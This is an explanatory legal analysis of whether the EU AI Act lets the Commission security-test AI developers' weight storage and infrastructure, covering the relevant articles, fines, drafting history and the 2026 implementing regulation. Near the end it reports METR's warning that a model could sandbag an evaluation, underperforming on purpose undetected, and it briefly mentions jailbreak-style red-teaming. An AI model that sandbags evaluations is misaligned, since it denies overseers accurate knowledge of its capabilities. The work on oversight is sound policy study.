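# Security testing under the AI Act's power to evaluate general-purpose AI models

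## The evaluation power, the security duty and the kinds of security test

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. A smaller set concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many of those products are built. The legal definition, shown beside the article text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, covers any model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into a variety of other products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Under Article 2, a provider based in California has the same standing as one based in Paris, according to the marked-up copy of the current Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's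 *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

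The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so national regulators do not enforce them. The AI Office's actions are legally the Commission's, and the drafters use the two names interchangeably.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model. The wording leaves open whether the Commission may also test the developer's own security, for instance by trying to break into its servers or inspecting the systems that store the model.

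### The security duty

A trained model is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. Article 55(1)(d) therefore requires a provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure.

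The duty comes with no list of controls and no prescribed test. The most detail is in Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, which help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. The threats it lists are accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It gives weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as examples of what to secure, and the methods it suggests include operational security measures, cybersecurity policies, and "cyber and physical access controls".

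The recital is softer than the article because it includes the qualifier "if appropriate", which the article lacks. The words come right after the mention of physical infrastructure, and it is hard to tell whether they qualify the infrastructure or the phrase that follows, "along the entire model lifecycle". The list of threats also combines two different problems. An attacker can circumvent safety measures with a cleverly worded prompt, but steals weights through a stolen password or a badly configured server. A tester who looks for one problem will usually miss the other.

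Whether security is "adequate" is also hard to judge from documents. A policy might allow only twenty people to read the weights while a forgotten service account gives several hundred access.

### From questions to fines

The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office regards technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and may use formal powers if those dialogues are not enough.

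The first formal step is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may ask for the documentation that providers must already keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A good deal of security evidence seems to be available at this step, such as network diagrams, lists of who can read the weights, and reports of tests the provider has paid for. But every answer comes from the provider, which cannot report a vulnerability it does not know about.

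The next stage is evaluation under Article 92, followed by the European Commission's power to request measures from providers. *Article 93* lists three kinds. Under point (a), the Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties common to providers of general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Point (b) covers mitigation measures where an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Under point (c), the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

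Article 55, the home of the security duty, is missing from point (a). On a plain reading, then, the Commission cannot use point (a) to tell a provider to fix its security. It needs point (b), and so a completed evaluation, or else the much blunter point (c). This may be a drafting accident. It still makes evaluation more important for security than for copyright paperwork, because without one the Commission has little between asking questions and either fining the provider or taking the model off the market. (A provider can also offer commitments during a dialogue, which the Commission may then make binding, but that depends on the provider's willingness.)

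Fines stand behind all of this. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the ceiling is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, which would include the security duty;
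- fails to answer a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

A provider can therefore be fined for refusing access, whatever the state of its security. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refused access and unanswered requests, but the consolidated Article 101 has no such lower tier. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company of Alphabet's size. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

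### Article 92, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's page *Article 92* has the current wording, consolidated on 27 July 2026 to include that month's amendments.

**Paragraph 1** lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two purposes, after consulting the Board, a body of member-state representatives. Point (a) covers evaluations to assess whether the provider complies with its obligations, but only "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient", so a request for information has to come first. Point (b) covers investigations of systemic risks at EU level. It applies only to models with systemic risk and requires no prior request for information. It is meant particularly for use after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but the Commission can act without one. An evaluator looking at security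 under point (a) would assess whether the protection is adequate. Under point (b), the evaluator would assess whether weak protection contributes to a systemic risk, which is harder to show.

Paragraph 2 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to evaluate on its behalf. They must meet the criteria for panel members in Article 68(2), which include expertise in AI and independence from any provider, and some penetration-testing firms could not show both.

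**Paragraph 3** lets the Commission request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which ordinary customers' software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs. Narrow and broad readings of the article differ mainly on how far the "further" means extend.

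Under paragraph 4, a request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to give access. A request for information under Article 91 must state its purpose but not separate reasons, so the Commission has somewhat more to justify when it requests access.

Paragraph 5 requires the provider to comply with the request. If the provider is a company, the people legally authorised to represent it must provide the access. Article 53 also places a general duty on providers to "cooperate as necessary" with the European Commission when it exercises its powers.

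Paragraph 6 requires the European Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for choosing experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out these rules, and its list of possible kinds of access includes access to the infrastructure that hosts a model.

Paragraph 7 lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access. The dialogue covers the provider's internal testing of the model, its internal safeguards against systemic risks, and "other internal procedures and measures" it has taken to reduce those risks. If the dialogue takes place, the provider may well have described its security arrangements to the Commission before anyone asks to see them.

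Nowhere in the seven paragraphs did the drafters define "evaluation", and they did not mention penetration tests or any other security test by name.

### Dates, and the problem of unreleased models

Providers have had to meet the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. For general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act applies from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This delay may matter less for security than it seems, because a developer that keeps an old model and a new one in the same storage must already protect that storage adequately for the new model.

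The Commission's power to evaluate unreleased models is less clear. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which goes further than the text clearly supports. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point. On the other hand, recital 115 refers to the entire lifecycle, and providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. The question matters for security because the weights of an unreleased model would be at least as attractive to a thief as those of a released one.

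### The kinds of security test

Security testing is any examination of how well systems withstand attack. It ranges from reading a settings file to staging an intrusion that lasts for months. The table lists the kinds of test roughly from least to most intrusive, and the findings in it are invented examples.

| Test | What the testers do | What they might find at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model red-teaming | Send the model hostile or devious inputs and record how it behaves | A phrasing that gets the model to write working attack code despite its safeguards |
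| Source-code review | Read program code in search of flaws | A function in the software that serves the model which skips the permission check for one type of request |
| Configuration review | Check settings, access rights and design documents without attacking anything | 400 accounts that can read the weights, where company policy allows 20 |
| Penetration test | Try, with authorisation, to break into named systems within an agreed scope | A route from a neglected test server to the storage that holds the weights |
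| Threat-led penetration test | Imitate a real attacker on live systems over a long period, with most of the defenders unaware | A dummy weights file that the testers copy out of the network, with no alarm for nine days |

The order is rough because the tests intrude in different ways. Reviewing source code puts no running system at risk, but it exposes trade secrets, and some companies might mind that more than a short penetration test. In its simplest form, model red-teaming needs little more than a customer's account.

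In a configuration review, the reviewer needs to see the system's settings, either through a read-only account or by watching an engineer open them. The reviewer then compares what the settings permit with what the company's policy permits. This finds errors cheaply and safely, but it cannot establish whether an attacker could exploit them, since another layer of defence may block the attack.

Penetration testers try to break into systems to find out whether an attacker could. They first agree with the owner on which systems they may attack, at what hours, by which techniques, and whom to call if something breaks. They then map the systems, look for a weakness, use it to get in, and see how much further they can go. They report each step with proof, so that the owner can fix the weakness and the testers can check the repair. They need the owner's authorisation because in most countries the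 same acts are a crime without it. If a developer rents its servers from a cloud company, the developer's permission may not be enough. Penetration testing can also crash a service or expose customers' data, risks that a configuration review largely avoids.

A threat-led penetration test starts from intelligence about who would attack a particular company and how those attackers usually work. Only a small group inside the company knows the test is under way. This secrecy lets the testers measure whether the defenders notice an intruder and how they respond, which is hard to measure well if the test is announced in advance. This kind of test is the most expensive and the riskiest, since the attack runs against the systems that customers are using.

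Security specialists and AI developers use the word "red-teaming" differently, which causes confusion. To security specialists, it means attacking an organisation as a real adversary would, through its networks, staff or premises. A threat-led penetration test is red-teaming in this older sense. AI developers mostly use the word for attacks on a model's behaviour through its inputs. The AI Act's term for this is "adversarial testing", which Article 55(1)(a) requires of providers whose models carry systemic risk. Refusing harmful requests does not make a model harder to steal, and a developer can truthfully report months of red-teaming in the AI sense without anyone having tested the security of its weight storage.

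Evaluators can red-team a model through an API, and Article 92(3) explicitly mentions source code. The remaining tests examine the systems around the model, which the article does not mention. The question is which of these tests the Commission can order.

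## What the wording of Article 92 allows

Article 92 can be read in three ways. On the narrow reading, the Commission may evaluate only the model, not the systems that store and protect it. On the broad reading, the Commission may examine whatever it needs to check that the provider is meeting any of its duties, which could include a penetration test. On the middle reading, the Commission's experts may look at the systems that protect the model but may not attack them.

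No court has chosen between these readings. The Commission has been able to use Article 92 only since 2 August 2026, too short a time for a dispute to reach judgment. Legal scholars have begun to write about the Act article by article. For example, *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) appears in a commentary edited by Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke. But lawyers have not agreed on whether Article 92 covers security tests. The three readings are drawn from the text, and no known school of lawyers supports any of them.

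### How an EU court would read it

An EU judge faced with an unclear provision looks at its wording, context and purpose. Judges read the words in their ordinary sense and compare the official language versions, which all have equal force. An argument that depends on one English preposition is therefore risky, because the Finnish text may have no equivalent. The context is the rest of the article, the rest of the Act and the recitals. The purpose is what the legislators wanted the rules to achieve, and judges tend to prefer a reading that makes a rule effective. Drafting history can also help, mostly to confirm a reading.

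Two other principles favour a cautious reading of Article 92. A public authority needs a legal basis to intrude on a company's private affairs, and a more serious intrusion calls for a clearer legal basis. Courts also interpret penalty provisions strictly, because a company must be able to tell beforehand what conduct will lead to a fine.

### The narrow reading

The European Commission's text of Article 92 provides for evaluations "of the general-purpose AI model concerned" and lets the Commission request access "to the general-purpose AI model concerned". Under the Act's definition, a model is something developers can build into other products. A provider's storage servers and password system are hard to fit into that definition, because developers don't build them into products such as chatbots.

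The best contextual support for this reading is the security duty in Article 55(1)(d), which lists the model and its physical infrastructure separately. The drafters would not have needed to add the infrastructure if "model" already included it. If "model" has the same meaning in Article 92, access to the model does not include access to the infrastructure.

Article 55(1) also separates model evaluation from cybersecurity. Point (a) requires a provider to evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, and point (d) requires it to protect the model and the infrastructure. On this view, an "evaluation" is a study of what the model does, and checking how well it is protected comes under cybersecurity instead. The negotiators kept the two apart from early on. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that members of the European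 Parliament asked for binding rules on cybersecurity and on the evaluation and testing of models, as separate items. The draft of 28 November 2023, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), put the two duties in different articles. Every provider of a general-purpose model had to evaluate it, but only providers of models with systemic risk had to meet the cybersecurity duty.

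Recital 114 of the AI Act weakens this argument, though. It names two objectives, reducing systemic risks and ensuring adequate cybersecurity, and then says that providers should perform model evaluations "to achieve those objectives". It therefore treats evaluating a model as something that can serve security. But the recital concerns the provider's own evaluations, and its example is adversarial testing of models, so it is weak evidence that an evaluation can extend to servers.

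A provider's lawyer would also compare Article 92 with wording elsewhere in EU law. Other EU laws explicitly require penetration tests. Under the AI Act, national authorities can conduct inspections when companies test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, according to a summary of the final compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Article 92 contains no power of inspection.

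Some security testing is possible even on the narrow reading. Testers can use an API to try to circumvent the model's safeguards, which is one of the threats the security duty is meant to address. They can also check whether repeated queries leak information about the weights. If they have the source code of the software that serves the model, they can look for missing permission checks. But they can't see who has access to the weight files or find out whether anyone would notice if the weights were stolen.

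Article 92(1)(a) is the strongest argument against the narrow reading. It allows the Commission to evaluate a model to assess the provider's compliance with "obligations under this Regulation", with no exception for security. It would be odd to let the Commission evaluate whether security is adequate while denying it access to most of what determines the answer.

A reasonable reply is that point (a) gives the reason for an evaluation without widening what can be examined. Prompting a model won't reveal the provider's copyright policy, for example, but a test may show that the model reproduces protected text, which is evidence about whether the policy works. Evaluations could supply part of the evidence on each duty, and requests for information could supply the rest. This reading is coherent, but it makes evaluation a poor tool for checking security, where the provider's own answers may be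 least reliable.

The reference to "source code" also fits poorly with the narrow reading. The code that trains or serves a model is separate from its weights, so the drafters evidently accepted that access to a model can include some of what surrounds it.

### The fine for refusing access

Article 101(1)(d) allows a fine where a provider "failed to make available to the Commission access to the general-purpose AI model" for an evaluation. Suppose a provider opens its API and hands over its source code, but refuses to show the Commission which employees can read the weights. In ordinary English, it has not failed to give access to the model, because the Commission's evaluators can use the model as much as they like.

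Judges should read penalty clauses strictly, which means not extending a penalty to conduct the law doesn't cover just because that conduct seems equally blameworthy. The principle comes from criminal law, but the EU courts also apply it, with some flexibility, to heavy administrative fines. A penalty clause can be general, and later decisions can clarify it, as long as a well-advised company could have foreseen the result. A large AI developer has plenty of legal advice, but it would still have a reasonable argument that it could not have foreseen, from the words "access to the model", a fine for closing its server logs to outsiders.

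The Commission could also try Article 101(1)(a), which lets it fine a provider that "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation". Those provisions might include the duty in Article 92(5) to comply with a request and the general duty to cooperate. But if point (a) covered every refusal, point (d) would be redundant, and judges avoid reading a law that way. Article 92(4) also requires a request for access to state the fines "for failure to provide access", so a provider that receives such a request might reasonably think the fine in point (d) is the only one.

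The penalty clause supports the narrow reading, because a judge would expect the power and its penalty to match, and the drafters used almost identical words for both. But it does not prove that reading, and it is weaker evidence than a clause about the power itself would be, because the Commission could have a lawful power to request something without a fine to enforce the request.

A drafting oddity in Article 101 is a reason not to put too much weight on single words in Article 92. Article 101 covers how the Commission sets "the fine or periodic penalty payment", but no clause in it creates a periodic penalty payment. The stray phrase was already in the November 2023 draft.

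### The broad reading

Supporters of the broad reading start from the purpose stated in Article 92(1)(a), which is to assess compliance "of the provider" with all its obligations under the Act. A provider of a model with systemic risk must protect the model's physical infrastructure, so they argue that evaluators must be able to examine that infrastructure. Paragraph 3 provides for access "For the purposes of paragraph 1", which ties the access to what the evaluators have to assess. If they have to assess server security, the "further appropriate technical means and tools" must allow them to do so.

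The phrase is open-ended, since the drafters did not write a closed list. The Council of the European Union's November draft offers some support for including infrastructure. Its list of documentation that providers must keep refers to "technical means (e.g., underlying infrastructure, tools)". In that passage, though, the means are what a customer needs to build the model into a product.

The main difficulty for the broad reading is that Article 92(3) gives the Commission access to the model *through* the means and tools. An evaluator may log on to a provider's computing cluster to run an experiment on the model, but it doesn't follow that the evaluator may examine the cluster's own defences. The broad reading has to treat the means of access as something the Commission may also evaluate. It also has to explain why the general words extend so far beyond the examples beside them. Judges often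 take general words in a list to cover only things of the same kind as the specific ones, and APIs and source code are both ways of getting at a model or understanding it.

The recitals support a broad reading of Article 92, within limits. The European Commission's *Recital 162* states that the AI Office should be able to carry out "all necessary actions" to monitor how the rules on general-purpose models work in practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 164* uses similar language about monitoring providers' compliance, and it names evaluations as one way to investigate possible infringements. But the AI Office is to investigate "in accordance with the powers provided for in this Regulation", so the scope of those powers still depends on Article 92.

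That recital also gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, the law under which national authorities check products. A separate article of that regulation contains powers to enter premises and carry out on-site inspections, but the recital does not mention adopting those powers.

A supporter of the broad reading could rely instead on Article 89 of the Act, where the phrase about "necessary actions to monitor" compliance is binding because it is in an operative article. But if Article 89 alone authorised intrusive tests, the Commission could ignore all the conditions in Articles 91 and 92, such as stating its legal basis, setting a deadline and consulting the Board.

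The broad reading would make the Act more effective. Under the European Commission's text of Article 93, the Commission normally needs a completed evaluation before it can ask a provider to fix a security weakness. If evaluations could not cover security, it would struggle to gather the necessary evidence. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't show that the security duty would be unenforceable. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the duty without an evaluation, and it can build a case from documents, incident reports and information from outsiders. But without security evaluations, it would lack a way to find a weakness before a thief exploits it.

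Even if the broad reading is correct about infrastructure, the phrase "appropriate technical means" is weak authority for a penetration test. Breaking into a server is a different intrusion from inspecting it with the owner's help, and it can also affect a cloud company or customers who have received no request from the Commission.

### What the negotiators changed

The drafting history is short because the chapter on general-purpose models was added late. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that on 7 November 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed letting the Commission require access to foundation models, as the negotiators then called them. For "high-impact" models, the Commission would have had to use adversarial evaluations by internal or qualified external red teams. The summary describes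 red teams as groups that pretend to be a threat actor, which is the older, security sense of the term, but the presidency may well have meant attacks on a model's behaviour. Either way, this was the closest the evaluation power came to naming a test by simulated attackers, and three weeks later it no longer mentioned red teams.

Negotiators reached political agreement in final talks on 6 to 8 December 2023, and officials continued the technical work in January. *Article 68j* (2024) reproduces the version that member-state representatives endorsed on 2 February, when the evaluation power was still numbered 68j. The changes are in two places.

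| Version | Name of the power | Means of access besides APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 28 November 2023 | "Ex-post evaluations" | "other appropriate technical means and tools enabling remote access" |
| Version endorsed on 2 February 2024 | "Evaluations" | "further appropriate technical means and tools, including through source code" |
| Act in force | "Evaluations" | "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" |

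The removal of "remote" is the strongest support here for the broad reading, because a provider could have relied on that word in the November draft to keep evaluators from working on its premises. Dropping "ex-post" also removed one argument against evaluating models before release, although models still in development remain excluded.

It isn't clear how much the negotiators meant by either change. The summary of the compromise that the Council of the European Union circulated in January 2024 describes the AI Office's new role but doesn't mention them. The simplest explanation for dropping "remote" may be that the negotiators added source code at the same time. Companies often insist that outsiders read valuable code on company premises, on a machine without an internet connection, and a rule limited to remote access would not have suited that arrangement. If so, the negotiators wanted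 evaluators to be able to read code on site and may never have thought about testing the site's network.

The negotiators widened the means of access to the model, but what they left unchanged is probably more telling. In all three versions, the Commission evaluates the model and gets access to the model. The November draft used the words "physical infrastructure" in its cybersecurity duty, so the negotiators knew the concept, but they did not add it to the evaluation power. The object of the penalty clause has also stayed the same since November 2023.

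A late change to paragraph 5 supports requests for more than access in the strict sense. The February version required providers to "provide the access requested". The Act's version first requires them to "supply the information requested" and mentions access only in the next sentence. Read literally, the paragraph therefore lets an evaluation request call for information too, such as access lists or network diagrams. However, the sentence about information closely matches one in Article 91(5), and someone probably copied it from there by mistake during the final editing. A court would be reluctant to rely heavily on it, but it is part of the law.

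### The middle reading

Under the middle reading, the security duty must have some connection with the evaluation power, but the idea of access limits what that power permits. Experts could read settings, interview engineers, compare the list of people who can open the weight files with company policy, and watch an administrator demonstrate how the alarms work, but they could not try to break in.

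The best textual support for reading Article 92 to allow security testing is Article 92(7), under which the dialogue before a request for access may cover "internal safeguards for preventing systemic risks". A control that stops thieves from copying a dangerous model is such a safeguard in the ordinary sense. Recital 115, in the European Commission's text, connects cybersecurity protection with systemic risks from malicious use or attacks, and lists model theft. The drafters therefore expected the AI Office to consider internal safeguards when preparing an evaluation, and it would be strange if the evaluators then had to ignore them.

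A supporter of the narrow reading can use the same wording to argue the opposite. The drafters mentioned internal safeguards in the paragraph on dialogue but not in the paragraph on access, so perhaps they meant the provider to describe its safeguards and the evaluators to test only the model. The dialogue is also optional, so the drafters are unlikely to have used it to extend the Commission's powers.

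The order of the steps also supports the middle reading. A request for information can clearly cover security, since the European Commission's text of Article 91 includes documentation drawn up under Article 55. A compliance evaluation follows when the answers are insufficient, so Articles 91 and 92 look like successive stages of the same inquiry. If the Commission asks about access to the weights and gets an insufficient answer, one would expect the evaluation to cover that access too.

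The ban on attacks is harder to find in the text. An evaluation can involve attacks of some kind, since Article 55(1)(a) includes adversarial testing in the evaluation of a model. So under the middle reading, evaluators may attack the model and look at the infrastructure but may not attack the infrastructure, a distinction the drafters did not write into the text.

The best argument that Article 92 excludes penetration testing rests on its verbs. A provider "provides" access or "makes it available", whereas a penetration tester tries to get access that nobody has given, and the result is interesting only for that reason. The distinction is a good one, but it does not hold in every case. Penetration testers often start from an ordinary account that the owner has created for them and see how far beyond it they can go. The provider has supplied the initial access in such a test, but it is disputed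 whether the request for access also covers what the testers do next.

The principle about intrusion fills some of the gap. Reading a configuration file with an engineer present exposes secrets but changes nothing, while an attack puts live services and customers' data at risk. A judge could properly find the general words of Article 92(3) sufficient for a configuration review but not for an attack, even if the text does not distinguish between them. The judge could base that conclusion on the word "appropriate", since a means that intrudes more than the purpose requires is not appropriate.

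On the Act alone, the middle reading seems the most likely to survive in court, mainly because the narrow reading discounts the Commission's power to check *all* obligations and the broad reading discounts the word "model". But the middle reading also has the least direct support in the wording, and a judge who cared most about wording could easily prefer the narrow one. A penetration test of the live systems that store a model's weights, carried out against the provider's will, would be the hardest test to defend.

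### Compliance or systemic risk

Whether the Commission can evaluate a model also depends on which of the two purposes it chooses. It can carry out a compliance evaluation under point (a) only where information from the provider is "insufficient", a word the Act does not define.

The information a provider supplies is plainly insufficient if it contains a contradiction that the provider can't explain. For example, a provider might tell the Commission that two managers must approve every request to read the model's weights, but then supply log extracts in which some requests have only one approval.

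The condition is hardest to apply when the provider has answered well. Suppose the provider sends everything the Commission asked for, the material is consistent, and it includes a recent report from an outside firm that tried to break in and failed. The Commission might still say that no document can prove that a system is secure. That is true of all documents, so if it were enough, the condition would never limit a security evaluation. A provider would argue that the Commission must identify a particular gap and explain why another request for information would not fill it. That seems the better view. The Commission makes the initial decision, but it must give reasons when it requests access, and a court can review them.

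The gap in the Commission's information should also limit the test. If the Commission doesn't know who can read the weights, it can find out from a configuration review. But that review won't settle whether the provider would notice an intruder, so doubt on that point strengthens the factual case for a simulated attack, though it doesn't make the legal basis any clearer.

Point (b) has no insufficiency condition. It applies only to models with systemic risk, but the security duty also binds only the providers of those models. The Commission could therefore in theory avoid the insufficiency condition in every security case by using point (b). A court might object if the file showed that the real question was compliance.

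Using point (b) as a shortcut would have two drawbacks for the Commission. First, under the definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu shows beside the article, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, whereas any company can have a badly configured server. The Commission would have to argue that theft would give those capabilities to people whom no filter or account ban could restrain, and that the harm could then spread at scale. This argument is plausible for a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, but it may not be for a less capable one. Second, point (b) lacks the phrase that best supports looking at infrastructure at all, which is the reference in point (a) to compliance with "obligations under this Regulation".

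## The July 2026 implementing regulation and access to hosting infrastructure

The Commission's detailed rules for evaluations mention servers, which Article 92 does not. The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and took comments from 12 March to 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final text on 20 July. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

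The regulation is an implementing act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission makes to put a statute into practice. The Commission adopted it after a committee of member-state officials gave its opinion, whereas the AI Act was passed by Parliament and the Council. If the regulation conflicts with the Act, the Act prevails, so the word "infrastructure" in the regulation supports the broad reading of Article 92 only if the Act allows that reading.

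### What the Commission may request

The European Commission requests access through a formal decision. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, the decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. It may also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond, which stops a provider from satisfying the decision with a connection too slow to use.

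The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may extend to:

- use of the model through an API;
- "internal access", a term the Commission left undefined;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- the "infrastructure used for hosting" the model;
- the ability to inspect the state of the system, and to "modify" it, while interacting with the model.

It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the words "but is not limited to" mean the list is not exhaustive. The Commission has to choose what it needs each time, and a request for access to the infrastructure does not automatically cover the source code.

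A developer may keep the master copies of its model's weights on storage that never serves a customer. A court would probably count this storage as "hosting" the model. A provider could argue otherwise, because "hosting" often means running a service for users. But the Swedish version, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces and which has equal legal force, uses the verb *hysa* (to house), which fits stored files at least as well as running services.

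The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. An automatic filter that suspends any account sending hostile prompts would clearly do so, and a rule that limits evaluators to one hour of use a week might too. Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require the provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access to the model. Article 2(4) requires the provider to give access without undue delay, so that the Commission can reach all the necessary elements "of the general-purpose AI model concerned". That phrase uses the Act's terms, and providers can cite it against a wide reading of the list.

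### What changed after the draft

PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, quoted much of the draft when it came out, including a disclaimer that it contained only "the preliminary views of the Commission services". Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* also summarises the draft. The table compares the draft with the final text on the points that matter most for access.

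| Point | Draft of 12 March 2026 | Final text of 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between access and purpose | No test of necessity or appropriateness | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Employee-level access | "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" | The same, with "but is not limited to" in front |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
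| Impediments | Provider must give access in a timely and effective manner | No constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation"; access "without undue delay" |
| Objections to experts | No formal way to object | Provider may submit "reasoned observations" on an expert |

The Commission made concessions on logging, experts and purpose, but partly offset them with the ban on constraints and the open-ended clause on employee access. The concession on experts is limited, because the Commission may end an appointment over a provider's observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria. The Commission left the item on hosting infrastructure unchanged.

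### How much access is too much

Trade associations, including BSA (2026) and CCIA Europe (2026), wrote much of the criticism. BSA represents business-software companies, including the model developers OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere and security firms such as Palo Alto Networks. CCIA Europe represents computer, communications and internet companies. An association's response is a compromise among its members, so it is only a rough guide to what a single member such as OpenAI would accept or oppose.

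Several respondents complained that the draft set no limit on access. BSA wanted only what was "necessary and proportionate" to the stated purpose. So did AI & Partners, a Dutch business association whose comments PPC Land reports, and the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) contains a similar request. (Actuaries have a stake because insurers are building these models into pricing and risk work.)

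The sentence the Commission added uses "appropriate", which is weaker than "necessary". In EU law, a proportionate measure must be both appropriate, meaning capable of achieving its aim, and necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would do as well. "Appropriate" alone covers only the first requirement. The difference may be small in practice, because proportionality binds the Commission whether or not a regulation mentions it, and recital 1 gives "ensure proportionality" as a reason for making the Commission specify the access it wants. Still, "necessary" would have helped a provider argue that the Commission could have learned the same thing from a configuration review.

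CCIA Europe asked the Commission to treat access to a model as a last resort, with APIs as the preferred method. It relied on Article 78(2) of the Act, under which authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for exercising their powers. The final text adopts neither proposal, but it does apply Article 78(2) to independent experts. Article 78(2) also binds the Commission, even though the regulation does not restate this, because the Act ranks above the regulation. It is less clear whether asking for permission to enter a system counts as requesting "data".

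BSA also asked for a compulsory dialogue with the provider before any access decision. The Commission left the dialogue optional, as it is in Article 92(7).

The clause on employee-level access drew some of the sharpest comments. AI & Partners called it "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", which is fair, because a developer that lets all its engineers read the weights would have to offer the Commission more access than a more careful developer that lets only five people do so. BSA wanted the clause deleted, and CCIA Europe warned of a "dangerous precedent". The Commission kept the clause and widened it. AI & Partners had also objected that a provider could not contest the terms of access before having to comply, citing the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The final text adds no procedure for contesting the terms, although a provider may ask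 for more time.

### Weights, and changes to a running system

BSA's most substantial objection was that the proposal would give outsiders access to model weights, which regulators tell developers to guard strictly. It cited *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues that catalogued 38 distinct ways to attack them. BSA also feared that governments with weaker security or hostile intentions would copy the demand. It argued that controlled API access, joint testing or a secure environment under the developer's control would give the AI Office everything it needed.

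Uuk (2026) took the opposite position in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the response of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He argued that testing through an API cannot reveal some systemic risks. His main example was the 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing. Uuk also cited a 2026 finding by Charnock and colleagues that outside evaluators usually cannot examine a model's internals.

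METR's warning is a reason to doubt BSA's claim that API access is enough, but not to reject the secure environment, where evaluators can load the weights and study the model's internals on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. The final text permits this arrangement, because the access decision sets the conditions and "access to model weights" doesn't have to mean delivering the files. But the text doesn't guarantee the arrangement, so the Commission rejected BSA's request to remove third-party access to weights and left providers to negotiate the details.

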